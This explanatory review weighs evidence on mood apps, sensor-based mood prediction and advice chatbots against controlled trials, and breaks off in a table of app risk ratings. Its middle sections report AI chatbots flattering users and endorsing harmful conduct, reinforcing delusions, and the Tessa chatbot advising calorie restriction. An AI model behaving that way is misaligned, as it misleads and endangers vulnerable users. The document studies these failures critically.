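Software can misjudge changes in depression over weeks, which might be easier to detect than passing moods. *OAK-Mind* (Ji, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used data from students who had answered two questions about depression twice, at least 50 days apart. The software received the first answers and two weeks of sensor data from before each occasion, and had to say whether each student had improved, stayed the same or got worse. Always answering "the same" was right for 45% of the 124 students in one dataset and 40% of the 40 students in another. Five conventional models, trained on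 other students in the same datasets, were right for between 31% and 48%, and several did worse than the fixed answer.

Ji and colleagues' own system scored 56% and 52%. It passes the sensor data through a chain of prompts to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a model since superseded, and adds summaries of research on sleep, activity and mood. In the smaller dataset, it got about five more students right than the fixed answer did. For anxiety, it led by 3 points in the larger dataset and 13 in the smaller. Accuracy is a harsh measure here, since software that always answers "the same" never finds anyone who is getting worse. Even so, the best system misjudged more than four students in ten.

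Letting the software learn about one person helps, but it is unclear how much. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Traditional Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Large Language Models*, forecast students' symptom levels a week ahead and tested the models on the last fifth of each student's record. The best model scored 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives four severity levels equal weight. Giving the deep-learning models each student's identity raised their scores by more than 0.3. Some of that gain may come from learning that a particular student usually has high symptom scores, which requires no sensor.

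In *Individual-Level Modeling of Depressive Symptom Severity Using Smartphone and Wearable Data*, Schreynemackers, Leimhofer and colleagues (2026) followed patients with recurrent depression for up to a year and built a separate model for each of the 11 who supplied enough data. They compared each model with a simple rule that always predicted the patient's own past average. The main models beat the rule for 8 of the 11, but for six of those eight the average error shrank by less than a quarter of a point on a 20-point scale. No patient's model met the accuracy standard the team had set in advance, so they replaced it with a test of whether the model beat the simple rule at all. The useful sensors also differed from patient to patient. *Use of Mobile Sensing Data for Longitudinal Monitoring and Prediction of Depression*, a systematic review, found only nine studies that had followed depression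 with phones or wearables for three months or more.

Many people already own a smartwatch that scores their stress. Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues (2025), in *Associations between ecological momentary assessment and passive sensor data*, had 781 students wear a Garmin watch for three months and report how they felt. For most of the students, the watch's stress readings and their own had "very weak to no associations", as quoted in The Star's *Smartwatches may be getting your stress levels wrong, study finds* (2025). *Assessing Stress Level Scores Against Wearables-Driven Physiological Measurements* (2025) reports that Garmin's score only slightly improved predictions of how stressed people felt, and that plain heart rate did better.

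A watch may measure the body correctly even when the mood inferred from the measurement is wrong. Both excitement and dread can make the heart race, and Garmin acknowledges that its stress score is not straightforward to interpret. Suggesting a breathing exercise to someone who is happily hurrying to a party would be a mistake.

Some results are much better. In *Stress Detection from Multimodal Wearable Sensor Data* (2025), models detected stress with about 88% accuracy and worked well for most people whose data was not used in training. In a harder, three-category version of the task, accuracy was below 64% for 3 of 21 subjects. Models using only movement data did as well as those using all the sensors, so the models may partly have recognised what people were doing when they were stressed. That would work outside the study only if stress and activity go together in the same way there.

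Asking a question such as "How do you feel?" avoids most of this error. Products that act on sensor data without asking are the most exposed to it.

### Picking the wrong action for this person

Even if the software correctly reads the user's mood as 3, it still has to know what helps this user, which is a different problem from knowing what helps people in general.

Jardas (2025), in *Developing a Treatment-Matching Algorithm for a Digital Single-Session Intervention in Depressed Adults*, tested whether an algorithm could predict who would benefit from a short online programme for depression. The data came from 828 adults and compared the programme with a waiting list. For each person, the algorithm calculated a Personalized Advantage Index, an estimate of how much better that person would do with the programme than without it. The index predicted who gained from the programme in the training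 data, from which the algorithm had learned (p = 0.003), but not in the validation set, which the researchers had kept apart.

An algorithm with many variables to choose from can always find some that happen to match the outcome in one group of people, so a second group is needed to show whether the pattern is real. The work is a conference poster about a single algorithm, so a better one might still succeed. But this algorithm had an easier choice than most mood recommenders, with two options rather than forty activities. The result was similar in the StayWell text-message trial, where the algorithm was not clearly better than random tips.

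Failure to match suggestions to individual users does harm when a suggestion helps most people but hurts some. For example, 100 users might repeat an encouraging phrase to themselves, with 70 feeling one point better and 30 feeling one point worse, for an average gain of 0.4. If listening to music would lift everybody by 0.3, software that learns from everyone's pooled ratings will rank the phrase above the music. That ranking is right on average, but it leaves 30 people 1.3 points worse off than if the software had suggested the music.

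The best-known evidence for such a split comes from a study of this kind of phrase, *Positive Self-Statements* (Wood, Perunovic and Lee, 2009). Students wrote down their thoughts for a few minutes, and some also had to repeat "I am a lovable person" to themselves whenever a bell rang. Among students with low self-esteem, those who repeated the phrase ended up in a worse mood than those who did not. Students with high self-esteem felt slightly better after repeating it. The psychologists proposed that a statement too far from what people believe about themselves brings contrary evidence to mind.

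The well-known finding that positive affirmations can harm people with low self-esteem is uncertain. Flynn and Bordieri tried to reproduce it in their 2020 paper, *On the Failure to Replicate Past Findings Regarding Positive Affirmations and Self-Esteem*, and did not find the harm. An app maker can't conclude that affirmations hurt people with low self-esteem, or that they don't. It would be sensible for an app to record users' self-esteem and check, because software without that variable can't detect whether affirmations affect people with low and high self-esteem differently.

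In *Can Seeking Happiness Make People Unhappy?*, Mauss, Tamir and colleagues (2011) had some women read an article praising the benefits of happiness and others read an article without that message. The women then watched a happy or a sad film. After the happy film, those who had read the praise of happiness felt less happy than the others, apparently because they were disappointed with their own reaction. After the sad film, the two groups did not differ. In later surveys, reported in *Unpacking the Pursuit of Happiness*, Zerwas, Ford and colleagues (2024) found that people who merely wanted to be happy were no worse off, but people who worried about their happiness and judged it tended to have lower wellbeing.

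A slider that appears after every walk might encourage that sort of judging, although neither study tested an app. The StayWell trial found no sign of this. People who only rated their mood each day improved about as much as people who also received tips, but everyone in the trial had to rate their mood, so it could not detect harm from the rating itself.

An algorithm that learns about each user separately could in principle detect that a phrase makes a particular user feel worse, but, like StayWell's, it would have too few tries.

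### Giving bad advice in words

The advice chatbots write is often good on first reading. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 50 requests for help from a Reddit forum about self-discipline. For each, they collected the top-voted reply, another highly ranked reply, and answers from two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-5. The judges were 161 people whose jobs involve giving advice, such as teachers, therapists, personal trainers and human resources staff. They did not know where the replies came from.

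The judges rated both chatbots above the top-voted human reply for likely effectiveness, clarity, support and fit to the person. The gap widened when they judged which advice would help most over several months. They preferred the chatbots' answers even though they often recognised them as machine-written.

This is the best evidence in favour of chatbot advice on everyday problems. The chatbot's replies beat a demanding human standard, since thousands of readers had had the chance to vote for something better. But the judges read only single replies, and nobody followed the advice. Kumar and colleagues had also removed posts about crises and self-harm, and they did not assess safety. Style may explain part of the preference. In the 25 threads that the team used for a second study, GPT-4o's replies averaged 191 words and the top Reddit replies 113. When a model polished the human replies,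 often making them much longer, new judges ranked them first for overall quality, although GPT-4o's polished replies stayed ahead for long-term benefit.

The judges rated GPT-4o slightly higher than GPT-5 on everything except flattery, where GPT-5 did a little better. GPT-5 was newer and more capable on general tests, so a newer model is not necessarily better at this. OpenAI has since replaced both models.

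One fault is hard to see in a single reply because it lies in what the reply leaves out. In *People overlook subtractive solutions to mental health problems*, Barry and Adelina (2025) distinguished additive advice, which tells someone to start or do more of something, such as taking up yoga, from subtractive advice, which tells them to stop or do less of something, such as quitting gambling. Across eight studies, people mostly gave additive advice.

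In the first study, 240 Americans read descriptions of people with symptoms of depression or anxiety, and on average gave each 2.8 pieces of additive advice (things to start doing) and 0.9 of subtractive advice (things to stop doing). On Reddit's forums for depression and anxiety, the averages were 1.9 and 0.2. The preference persisted even when the researchers explained the difference, gave examples, and provided five boxes for things to stop before five boxes for things to start. In another study, 190 people rated additive advice more effective and more feasible.

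There were two exceptions. People gave the two kinds of advice about equally when advising a close friend, or a stranger whose only problems were harmful habits rather than a lack of healthy ones. GPT-4o, which gave 800 answers in the last study, gave more additive advice in every condition, including to people described only by the harmful things they did. It also offered more additive suggestions than any human participant. GPT-4o is no longer a leading model, and Barry and Adelina tested no other.

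Barry and Adelina also did not test whether additive advice works worse. It may well work better, in which case the habit would be no error. The concern is that a user who is already exhausted may be told to take a walk, keep a journal, do a breathing exercise and call a friend, when what would help is to stop answering work messages at eleven at night. Activity apps share the tendency because of how they are built. A catalogue of pleasant activities such as neck rolls, swimming and baking cookies has no obvious place for "do less". The exception for friends suggests a remedy, since friends know what a person is already doing. Barry and Adelina recommend that chatbots ask about this before they give advice.

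Advice about other people carries a further risk, because the chatbot gets only one side of the story. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in March 2026) measured how often 11 language models endorse what a user has done. According to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, the models endorsed the user 49% more often than humans did, on general requests for advice and on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had judged the poster to be in the wrong in all 2,000 cases. The models also endorsed 47% of thousands of statements describing harmful conduct, including deceit and illegal acts.

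The endorsements seldom sound like flattery. One user had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, and the reply began, "Your actions, while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship.

The researchers tested how such replies affect people in experiments with more than 2,400 participants in the published version. In one, 804 people read a dispute from the forum, then either a flattering reply or one that agreed with the forum's verdict, and answered as if the dispute were their own. In another, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to be flattering or not. All ratings were on a scale from 1 to 7.

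| Effect of the flattering chatbot, compared with the other | Dispute on paper | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | up 2.04 points | up 1.04 points |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | down 1.45 points | down 0.49 points |
| Rated quality of the replies | up 9% | up 9% |

The live chat is the more realistic test, and its effects are smaller, as one would expect when people know their own conflict well. The researchers measured intentions straight after the conversation, so the results do not show whether people went on to apologise less often. The effect stayed almost the same after the researchers accounted for personality, age and attitudes to AI. In the transcripts, the flattering chatbot mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which is one likely cause of the effect.

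The 11 models predate October 2025, and their makers have since replaced the commercial ones, so the percentages may no longer hold. The participants' reactions are less likely to have changed. They trusted the flattering chatbot more, were more willing to use it again, and judged it just as objective as the other chatbot.

This last result also bears on the Reddit comparison. Kumar and colleagues' judges rated replies to people who wanted to stop procrastinating. Encouragement does little harm there, and no other person's side of the story is missing. In a quarrel, people may give their highest rating to a reply that keeps the quarrel going, and quality ratings would not show that error. The Stanford team found that it could modify models to flatter less, and that having a model begin its answer with "wait a minute" makes it more critical.

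## Do people who follow the suggestions feel better?

Professionals can give high ratings to advice that does nothing for the person who follows it. To find out whether the advice helps, researchers have to ask people how they feel before and after using the software. Users often report feeling better, but people in a comparison group can also improve a good deal.

### Why before-and-after scores mislead

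In spring 2025, about 1,500 American adults with symptoms of depression spent ten minutes learning about trout through a short video, a reading passage, multiple-choice questions and a writing exercise. Kaveladze, Voelkel and colleagues (2026), in *A crowdsourced megastudy of 12 digital single-session interventions for depression*, chose the subject because it should have little influence on mood. Four weeks later, the group's average PHQ-9 score had fallen by 2.99 points. That is an effect size of 0.58 relative to the group's own starting scores, which is larger than most apps achieve against a control group.

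Much of the fall probably comes from the trial's entry requirement, a score of at least 10 on the PHQ-9. Someone who usually scores 8 can get in after a bad fortnight, while someone who usually scores 12 can be kept out after a good one. The group therefore starts above its usual level and drifts back, which is called regression to the mean. Low mood also often eases with time, and 60% of the participants had received some mental health support in the previous month. In the StayWell text-message trial, people who only rated their mood each day also improved, by 2.7 points in 60 days.

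Headline figures often omit a comparison group. According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), people with depression who used Therabot, a therapy chatbot built at the university, had an average 51% reduction in symptoms from the start of the trial. By the same measure, the trout group improved by about 19%. Subtracting 19 from 51 wouldn't give Therabot's effect, because its users had diagnosed disorders and might have recovered at a different rate without it. Only a comparison group from the same trial can show how much the chatbot contributed.

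Yuna is a chatbot that employers offer to their staff. In *Immediate and Sustained Improvements in Mood and Stress Associated With Yuna*, McAlister, Jewell and colleagues (2026) analysed records from 5,549 users, who rated their mood and stress on sliders before and after each session. The study had no control group. Mood improved within a session by an effect size of 0.55 and stress by 0.56. Women's mood improved by about a tenth of the slider's length and men's by somewhat less.

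The app required users to rate how they felt before a session but not afterwards, and 75% of sessions have no second rating. Users who found the conversation useless and closed the app probably didn't leave one. Those who felt worst beforehand also improved most. The app may have helped them, but regression to the mean would produce the same pattern even if it had not.

If the improvements in mood lasted, people would begin later sessions in a better mood. Among the 1,838 users with more than one session, starting mood improved by 0.0002 per session on a scale from 0 to 1. At that rate, users would need 500 sessions to gain as much as a single session appears to give, and the median user had one session. Starting mood is an imperfect test, since people may open the app mainly when they feel low, even if they are doing well in general. Still, there is very little evidence for the word "sustained"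 in the paper's title. McAlister and colleagues, three of whom work for a company that does research with industry partners, acknowledge that without a control group they cannot say what caused the changes.

### Twelve ten-minute programmes

Kaveladze and colleagues invited anyone aged 13 or over to submit an online, self-guided programme for depression lasting no more than ten minutes. They received 66 submissions and tested 11 of them in a trial of 7,505 people, along with an existing behavioural activation programme in which users write a plan of rewarding activities. The control group took a lesson about trout. The programmes were one-off lessons rather than apps for daily use, but they cover much of what mood recommenders suggest, including mindfulness, savouring good moments and questioning negative thoughts.

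Immediately afterwards, people in 11 of the 12 programmes felt more able to find ways round their problems than the trout group did, with effect sizes of up to 0.37. By four weeks, most of this had faded, but two programmes had reduced depression by clearly more than the trout lesson. Interactive Cognitive Reappraisal, in which users learn to reframe a negative thought and then practise on one of their own, lowered PHQ-9 scores by 0.76 points more than the trout lesson did (d = 0.15). Mindful Attention Skills, a series of video lessons, lowered them by 0.72 points more (d = 0.14).

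Neither result remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. With twelve independent comparisons and no real effects, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, which gives a threshold of 0.4% here. The two programmes had p-values of 1.4% and 1.8%. The programmes may still work a little, but their true effects are probably smaller than 0.15, because the best performers out of twelve also tend to be ones that benefited from chance.

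On average, the twelve programmes improved mood by 0.35 points more than the trout lesson did (d = 0.07). Users of a typical programme therefore improved by about 3.3 points, roughly nine-tenths of which would have happened anyway. The behavioural activation programme, the one most similar to activity apps, had an effect of 0.08 that chance could explain. Chance could also explain the 0.05 effect of a programme in which a language model wrote a story about someone overcoming the user's own negative thought.

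One of the twelve programmes, the Personalized Intervention Recommender, asked users which symptom they most wanted to improve, then suggested a source of support that matched their preferences and capacity, such as a self-guided app or a therapist. It recommended where to seek help later rather than something to do now. It was the only programme with no clear gain on any of the four outcomes measured straight afterwards. At four weeks its effect on depression was 0.10, the third largest of the twelve, but this too could have been due to chance.

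Its users also reported a smaller rise in readiness to change than the trout group did (d = −0.14). Perhaps they had hoped for a change that never came, or perhaps the trout group, who had signed up to test a mental health resource and learned about fish instead, still expected to receive one. The measure is weak evidence for either explanation because it consisted of two questions whose answers did not agree closely with each other. It is also unclear whether the difference remained statistically significant after correction. Kaveladze and colleagues do not list it among the results that lost significance, but in their 2025 preprint it did.

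The participants were online workers who earned $4.25 for completing the study, and many were probably not looking for help. People who seek out a programme might try harder with it, but they might also abandon it sooner because nobody is paying them to finish.

### Acting on a chatbot's advice

A chatbot can tell users what to do about their own problems, which a general lesson leaves them to work out. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a chatbot gives this kind of advice, in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*. Most of the team work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. They recruited 2,302 people, chosen to be representative of the UK population, and asked each to pick health, careers or relationships as a topic.

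The researchers randomly assigned participants to nine groups for a 20-minute conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Eight groups, one for each combination of three settings, received advice on their topic. The settings were whether the chatbot had instructions based on psychological therapies, whether its advice was concrete or general, and whether it had the person's demographic details and questionnaire answers. The control group talked to the same model about hobbies and interests. About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later.

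Of those who received advice on a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed it. Access to personal data raised the rate from 73.6% to 77.7%. The chatbot also offered tips to the hobbies group, where 59.5% said they had followed them. People were about as likely to follow advice with serious consequences as trivial advice. Among those with the most severe problems, 62% followed the advice.

Harmful advice was rare. A smaller model, trained on judgements by clinicians, career coaches and relationship counsellors, screened every message, and the system replaced flagged messages before participants saw them. The researchers read the flagged messages and judged that potentially harmful ones made up 0.09% of all the chatbot's messages. Without the filter, 22 people, or about 1% of the sample, would have received at least one. The count excludes any harmful messages the screening model missed.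 It also comes from short conversations, mostly about everyday problems, so it is weak evidence of what a person in crisis might receive over several months.

People who received advice did not end up feeling better than people who chatted about hobbies. Straight after the conversation, wellbeing was slightly lower in the advice groups, which is unsurprising after 20 minutes spent on a problem. Two to three weeks later, the groups did not detectably differ. The estimated gap was −0.02 on a combined score from ten questionnaires, with a plausible range from −0.07 to 0.04. Advice that used personal data did slightly better than advice that didn't, by 0.05, but this only brought the personalised groups level with the hobbies group.

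People who followed the advice felt better than people who ignored it, which is the comparison that satisfied users and app marketers are most likely to make. But in the hobbies group, people who acted on their tips also felt better than those who did not, by at least as much. People who are ready to make changes are more likely to act on advice and also more likely to improve without it. Researchers can randomly assign who receives advice but not who follows it, so the difference between followers and non-followers may have nothing to do with the advice.

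A control group helps researchers avoid blaming chatbots unfairly, as well as giving them undeserved credit. Between 6% and 8% of participants in each group moved into the range that suggests depression or anxiety, or got markedly worse. Without the hobbies group for comparison, a critic could have blamed the advice for these declines.

The trial tested a single conversation, so it can't show what months of advice would do. Because every participant used a chatbot, both kinds of conversation might have helped, or neither. Wellbeing returned to roughly its starting level after both, so a large lasting benefit from either is unlikely.

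### Six weeks with a wellbeing app

Cachia and colleagues tested longer use by giving half of their 486 students the Flourish app for six weeks and asking them to use it at least two days a week, while the other half waited. Both groups earned course credit or research credit. By the sixth week, app users reported more positive feelings than the waiting group (d = 0.33). They also reported more resilience, less loneliness and a stronger sense of belonging. The app had no detectable effect on negative feelings, depression, anxiety or stress. The researchers suggest that the students, who were mostly healthy, had little room to improve on those measures.

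The positive results are fragile. The main table lists 11 tests of whether the two groups' scores diverged over time, and eight have p-values below 0.05. Dividing 0.05 by 11 to account for the number of tests gives a threshold of 0.0045, and the lowest p-value, for feeling calm, is 0.013. None of the eight passes the milder Benjamini–Hochberg method either, which limits the expected share of false findings among those accepted, though loneliness comes close, with a p-value of 0.040 against a threshold of 0.036.

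Eight results out of eleven are still far more than chance would usually produce if the app did nothing and the measures were independent, but the measures overlap. A student who is in a good mood on the day of the last survey may give higher answers about calm, belonging and the meaning of life, so the eight results are closer to one or two separate findings. The strongest single result is for positive feelings at week six, with a p-value of 0.002. It would survive strict correction for about 20 comparisons, so it passes if each scale is counted once per follow-up survey (18 comparisons) but fails if the sub-scales for feelings are counted as well (36).

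Even a solid result would have more than one explanation. The students knew whether they had the app and could guess what the researchers hoped to find, and some of the researchers have ties to the company. The more basic problem is that comparing the app with a waiting list cannot separate the effect of Sunnie's suggestions from the effect of receiving something.

The missing effect on depression is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the trial was small. A rule of thumb gives the number of people a trial needs in each group:

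n ≈ 16 / d²

The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², or 15.7, rounded up. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false positive, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. With 243 people per group, the smallest effect a trial can reliably detect is √(16/243), or about 0.25. By week six, only about 175 students per group were still answering, which raises that minimum to 0.30. If Flourish reduced depression by 0.15, as much as the best of the ten-minute programmes, this trial would probably have missed it. Detecting that effect reliably would take about 710 people per group.

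### Six months with an app in Mexico

*The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care* (Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez, 2026) reports a trial of roughly that size, and its results are the best evidence in favour of the software. The researchers used Facebook and Instagram advertisements to recruit 1,964 women in Mexico with at least mild symptoms of distress. They excluded women with higher incomes or postgraduate degrees to reach people with poor access to care. Half received free access to Mindsurf, an app with a mood diary, guided exercises and a chatbot that uses techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), and the other half got access after six months. The researchers declare no financial ties to the company.

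Over six months, the app improved a combined measure of depression, anxiety, stress and wellbeing by 0.29 standard deviations. Averaged over the surveys, 50% of women with the app had at least moderate depression, compared with 62% of those without it. Severe depression was also less common in the app group, which suggests that the average gain does not conceal harm to the people in most distress. Women with the app slept about ten minutes longer a night and missed slightly less work. The app costs about a dollar per user per month when institutions buy it in bulk.

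Before seeing the result, economists and mental health experts predicted a gain of 0.12 after two months, but the measured gain was about 0.30.

Oddly, the gain also lasted after most of the women had stopped using the app. In the first week, 82% of the women in the app group used it, but by three months only 22% did, according to *Can AI-Powered Mental Health Apps Improve Well-Being* (2026), the researchers' summary for the institute RFBerlin. The researchers then randomly chose some of the women to keep full access for another three months. Those women used the app more but improved no further. At six months, the overall gain was still 0.25.

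Angelucci and colleagues think that the women learned useful habits early and kept them. Women who had the app reported practising more of what it recommends, such as breathing exercises, sleep routines and setting boundaries with others. Better sleep and healthier behaviour could statistically account for up to half of the gain in mental health. The benefit could instead have come from receiving help at a hard time, which also would not depend on how much anyone used the app. But encouragement alone seems unlikely to have produced a gain that lasted six months in women who had mostly stopped opening the app.

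The outcomes are self-reported, and the women knew which group they were in. To check whether participants were answering to please them, the researchers told a random subset what they expected to find, but this did not enlarge the effect. The larger limitation is that the control group had no app, so the trial can't show whether the suggestions or some other part of Mindsurf helped. Mindsurf also has a little clinical oversight, so its results may not carry over to products without it. Mental health professionals review a sample of anonymised conversations, and software flags signs of acute distress for follow-up.

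### What the pooled trials add

A meta-analysis combines the results of many trials, so it can detect effects too small for any one of them to detect. Flaws in those trials also carry over into the combined result.

Kraiss, Fiß and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying what works in mental health apps*, analysed 169 app trials with 41,807 participants to find which ingredients went with greater improvement. Activity scheduling, which is close to what activity recommenders do, was among the ingredients most consistently associated with falls in depression (−0.36). Behavioural activation followed at −0.31, relaxation at −0.30 and mindfulness at −0.23.

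These figures are less informative than they look. App groups had 6.8 ingredients on average and comparison groups had 0.7, but the researchers tested one ingredient at a time. The estimate for each ingredient therefore includes some of the difference between having an app and having none, which may be why so many ingredients seem to help by similar amounts. In 80 of the 167 comparison groups, people waited or received nothing. Dropout was 28% in the app groups and 24% in the others, and fewer than half the trials handled dropout in a way that carried a low risk of bias.

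For chatbots, the pooled effects on depression are somewhat larger and much less certain.

| Review | Trials of | Trials | Effect on depression | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*, citing an earlier meta-analysis | Mental health chatbots up to 2022 | 32 in all | 0.29 | 0.20 to 0.38 |
| *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* | CBT chatbots | 10 | 0.40 | 0.17 to 0.62 |
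| *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* | AI chatbots | 11 | 0.46 | −0.10 to 1.02 |

Positive numbers in the table favour the chatbot. The range in the bottom row includes zero because the trials' results vary so much. Based on that review, a new trial of a similar chatbot would be expected to find an effect anywhere from 1.50 in the chatbot's favour to 0.58 against it. For anxiety, the review of CBT chatbots found almost no effect (0.03 across eight trials), while the older meta-analysis had found an effect of 0.29. The two reviews pooled different chatbots, so the difference may not be a real decline, but it is a reason to doubt that a benefit for low mood extends to anxiety.

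Recent trials of AI chatbots are consistent with this evidence. Baranwal (2026) reports in *Conversational AI platform provides Modest Mental Health Benefits in Students* that, in the trial of distressed Israeli students, the AI platform modestly reduced anxiety and depression over 12 weeks with no serious adverse effects. *Efficacy of a conversational AI agent for psychiatric symptoms* adds that students who felt a stronger bond with the chatbot improved more. The bond may have helped them, or they may have bonded with the chatbot because they were getting better.

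In the pilot study of 185 adults described earlier, depression fell more over three weeks with either the therapy chatbot or ordinary ChatGPT than with neither, according to *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*. The two chatbots did not differ significantly, but with about 62 people per group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.5 standard deviations or more. That is larger than the effect most chatbots have over a waiting list, so the trial can't rule out that the therapy chatbot's special design helps.

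Flourish and the UK trial both ran on GPT-4o, so neither can show what advice from newer models would do.

### Where the trials agree

The four large trials used different products and outcome measures, but their results differ consistently by comparison group. The last column estimates the smallest effect each trial could detect, by applying the 16/d² rule to the number of people who answered the final survey. These estimates are somewhat pessimistic because adjusting for starting scores lets a trial detect smaller effects.

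| Trial | Compared with | Final survey | Difference at that point | Smallest effect reliably detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaveladze and colleagues, ten-minute programmes | A lesson about trout | 4 weeks | Depression: 0.07 on average, 0.15 at best | 0.17 for one programme |
| Luettgau and colleagues, one advice session | A chat about hobbies | 2 to 3 weeks | Wellbeing: none detected | 0.19 |
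| Cachia and colleagues, Flourish | A waiting list | 6 weeks | Positive feelings: 0.33; depression: none detected | 0.30 |
| Angelucci and colleagues, Mindsurf | A waiting list | 6 months | Mental health: 0.25 | 0.14 |

The software's lasting advantage was close to zero when the comparison group had something else to do, and around 0.3 when that group waited. Much of the benefit may come from attention and expectation, which a lesson about trout or a chat about hobbies also provides. However, the trials with the stricter comparisons also tested only 10 or 20 minutes of use, while the Mexican women averaged about four hours over six months, so the small effects may reflect the small dose. None of the four trials can separate the two explanations, because none compared months of using a mood app with months of using an equally engaging app without the advice.

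In all four trials, the software's average advantage at the final survey was at most about a third of a standard deviation, and its users were on average no worse off in depression or wellbeing than the comparison group. It is less clear whether gains last. Gains from the ten-minute programmes had mostly faded by four weeks, whereas Flourish's lead in positive feelings grew from 0.23 in week four to 0.33 in week six, and Mindsurf's benefit slipped only from about 0.30 to 0.25 over six months. For the Sunday-evening user, a rise from 3 to 5 after a walk is believable as a description of that evening, but it is poor evidence of how the user will feel next month.

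## What does a clinician do that the software does not?

A large part of a clinician's work is finding the few people whose low mood needs something other than an activity such as a walk. The average results of trials can hide these people. A clinician also rules out advice that would be unsafe for a particular patient, watches for deterioration, acts in a crisis and answers for mistakes. A mood recommender mostly chooses activities.

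### Finding the cause

The PHQ-9's instructions say that clinicians should not diagnose depression from the score alone. They must first rule out normal bereavement, a past manic episode, and any physical illness, medicine or other drug that could be causing the symptoms. Someone whose husband died last month may score 14 and need time and company more than treatment. An underactive thyroid can cause tiredness, poor concentration and low mood, but a blood test detects it and hormone tablets treat it. Steroid tablets can also lower mood, in which case a doctor may change the dose. A past manic episode, meaning a week or more of unusually high energy and little need for sleep, points to bipolar disorder. Antidepressants alone can be the wrong treatment for bipolar disorder because they set off mania in some patients.

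The user who rates their mood 3 on a Sunday evening could be any of these people, and the app would suggest the walk to all of them. The walk might help a little, which could lead someone with a thyroid problem to put off a blood test. Software could ask about bereavement, medicines and past periods of unusually high mood when a user signs up. But it can't order a blood test, and a company that screened its users for illness would find it harder to keep calling its app a wellness product.

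Professionals assess a patient using tone of voice, facial expression, body language and the patient's history, and a typed conversation leaves most of this out. This is one reason for the main recommendation in the American Psychological Association's November 2025 advisory, that people should not rely on generative chatbots or wellness apps for psychotherapy or psychological treatment. The association gives four other reasons. Users may feel a one-sided bond with software that flatters them. Developers train many chatbots on unvetted internet text, most of it in English and from Western countries. Some products claim credentials they don't have, and none handles a crisis reliably.

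The association represents psychologists, who have a stake in the question, but its position is fairly moderate. It accepts the software as a supplement to professional care and cites studies in which people who used purpose-built apps reported less stress, loneliness and depression. It also asks patients to tell their clinicians which apps they use, and clinicians to ask. One worry is that nobody knows what patients do when a chatbot and a therapist give conflicting advice.

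### Advice that is safe for most people

Reassurance is usually harmless, but it can make obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) worse. Suppose a user with OCD writes that they may have left the stove on, and the app replies that they almost certainly turned it off. The relief lasts a few minutes, the doubt comes back, and the person learns to ask again. In the standard treatment, exposure and response prevention, the patient faces the doubt without reassurance until the anxiety falls by itself.

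Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps*, a May 2026 assessment by an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, uses OCD to explain how a product can do more harm the more someone uses it. A sister who keeps being asked the same question will tire of it by the tenth time and may say so, but a chatbot replies at any hour. The argument is based on how OCD and its treatment work, since the assessment did not follow users to see whether their symptoms got worse.

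Simulations and patient records lend the concern some support. *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* (Becker's Behavioral Health) reports that researchers ran 810 simulated conversations between nine chatbots and 30 invented users with vulnerabilities such as depression and psychosis, and found that the chatbots could reinforce harmful patterns of thought. *AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns* (NR Times, 2026) describes a search of nearly 54,000 patients' health records that found cases in which chatbot use appeared to have worsened delusions, and possibly mania, suicidal thoughts and eating disorders. The search can't show how common such cases are, because a record mentions a chatbot only if the patient brought it up and the clinician wrote it down.

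The best-known case of general advice reaching the wrong people is Tessa, a chatbot that the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) offered to help prevent eating disorders. Academic psychologists had designed it to send only replies written in advance by people. In a randomised trial with 700 women at risk of an eating disorder, it slightly reduced worries about weight and shape over six months, compared with a waiting list. In spring 2023, NEDA announced that it would close its helpline but keep Tessa in service. In late May, Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had had an eating disorder, reported that Tessa had advised her to count calories, weigh herself every week and eat less than she burned. NEDA withdrew the chatbot on 30 May.

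That is ordinary advice for most adults who want to lose weight, but it can help keep someone with an eating disorder ill. Cass, the company that ran Tessa, had added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI, and NEDA said nobody had consulted it about the change. The trial had therefore tested a different product from the one that advised Maxwell, and a user had to expose the fault.

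### Noticing that someone is getting worse

A mood app can collect a rating every day, while a therapist may see a patient only every week or two. A simple rule can detect seven low ratings in a row, but in an unsupervised product it can only send the user another message. People who are getting worse may also stop opening the app. A therapist may phone a patient who misses two appointments, but the app sends these users the same reminder it sends to people who have lost interest.

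Much of a clinician's skill lies in putting separate signs together. Between January and April 2026, Common Sense Media and Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab tested whether five apps could do this, using accounts for invented children aged 8 to 15. In more than 3,100 exchanges, the testers raised problems ranging from school stress to eating disorders, mania, psychosis and suicidal thoughts. Stanford psychiatrists read all the transcripts and judged whether the replies met clinical standards for recognising danger, keeping proper boundaries and referring people to care.

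| App | How young people get it | Who can step in | Risk rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar | Through school | Trained coaches, who send every message; AI suggests wording and flags concerns | Minimal |
| Alongside | Through school | School staff, who receive alerts about risky chats with the bot | Low |
| Wysa (consumer version) | App store | Nobody | Unacceptable |
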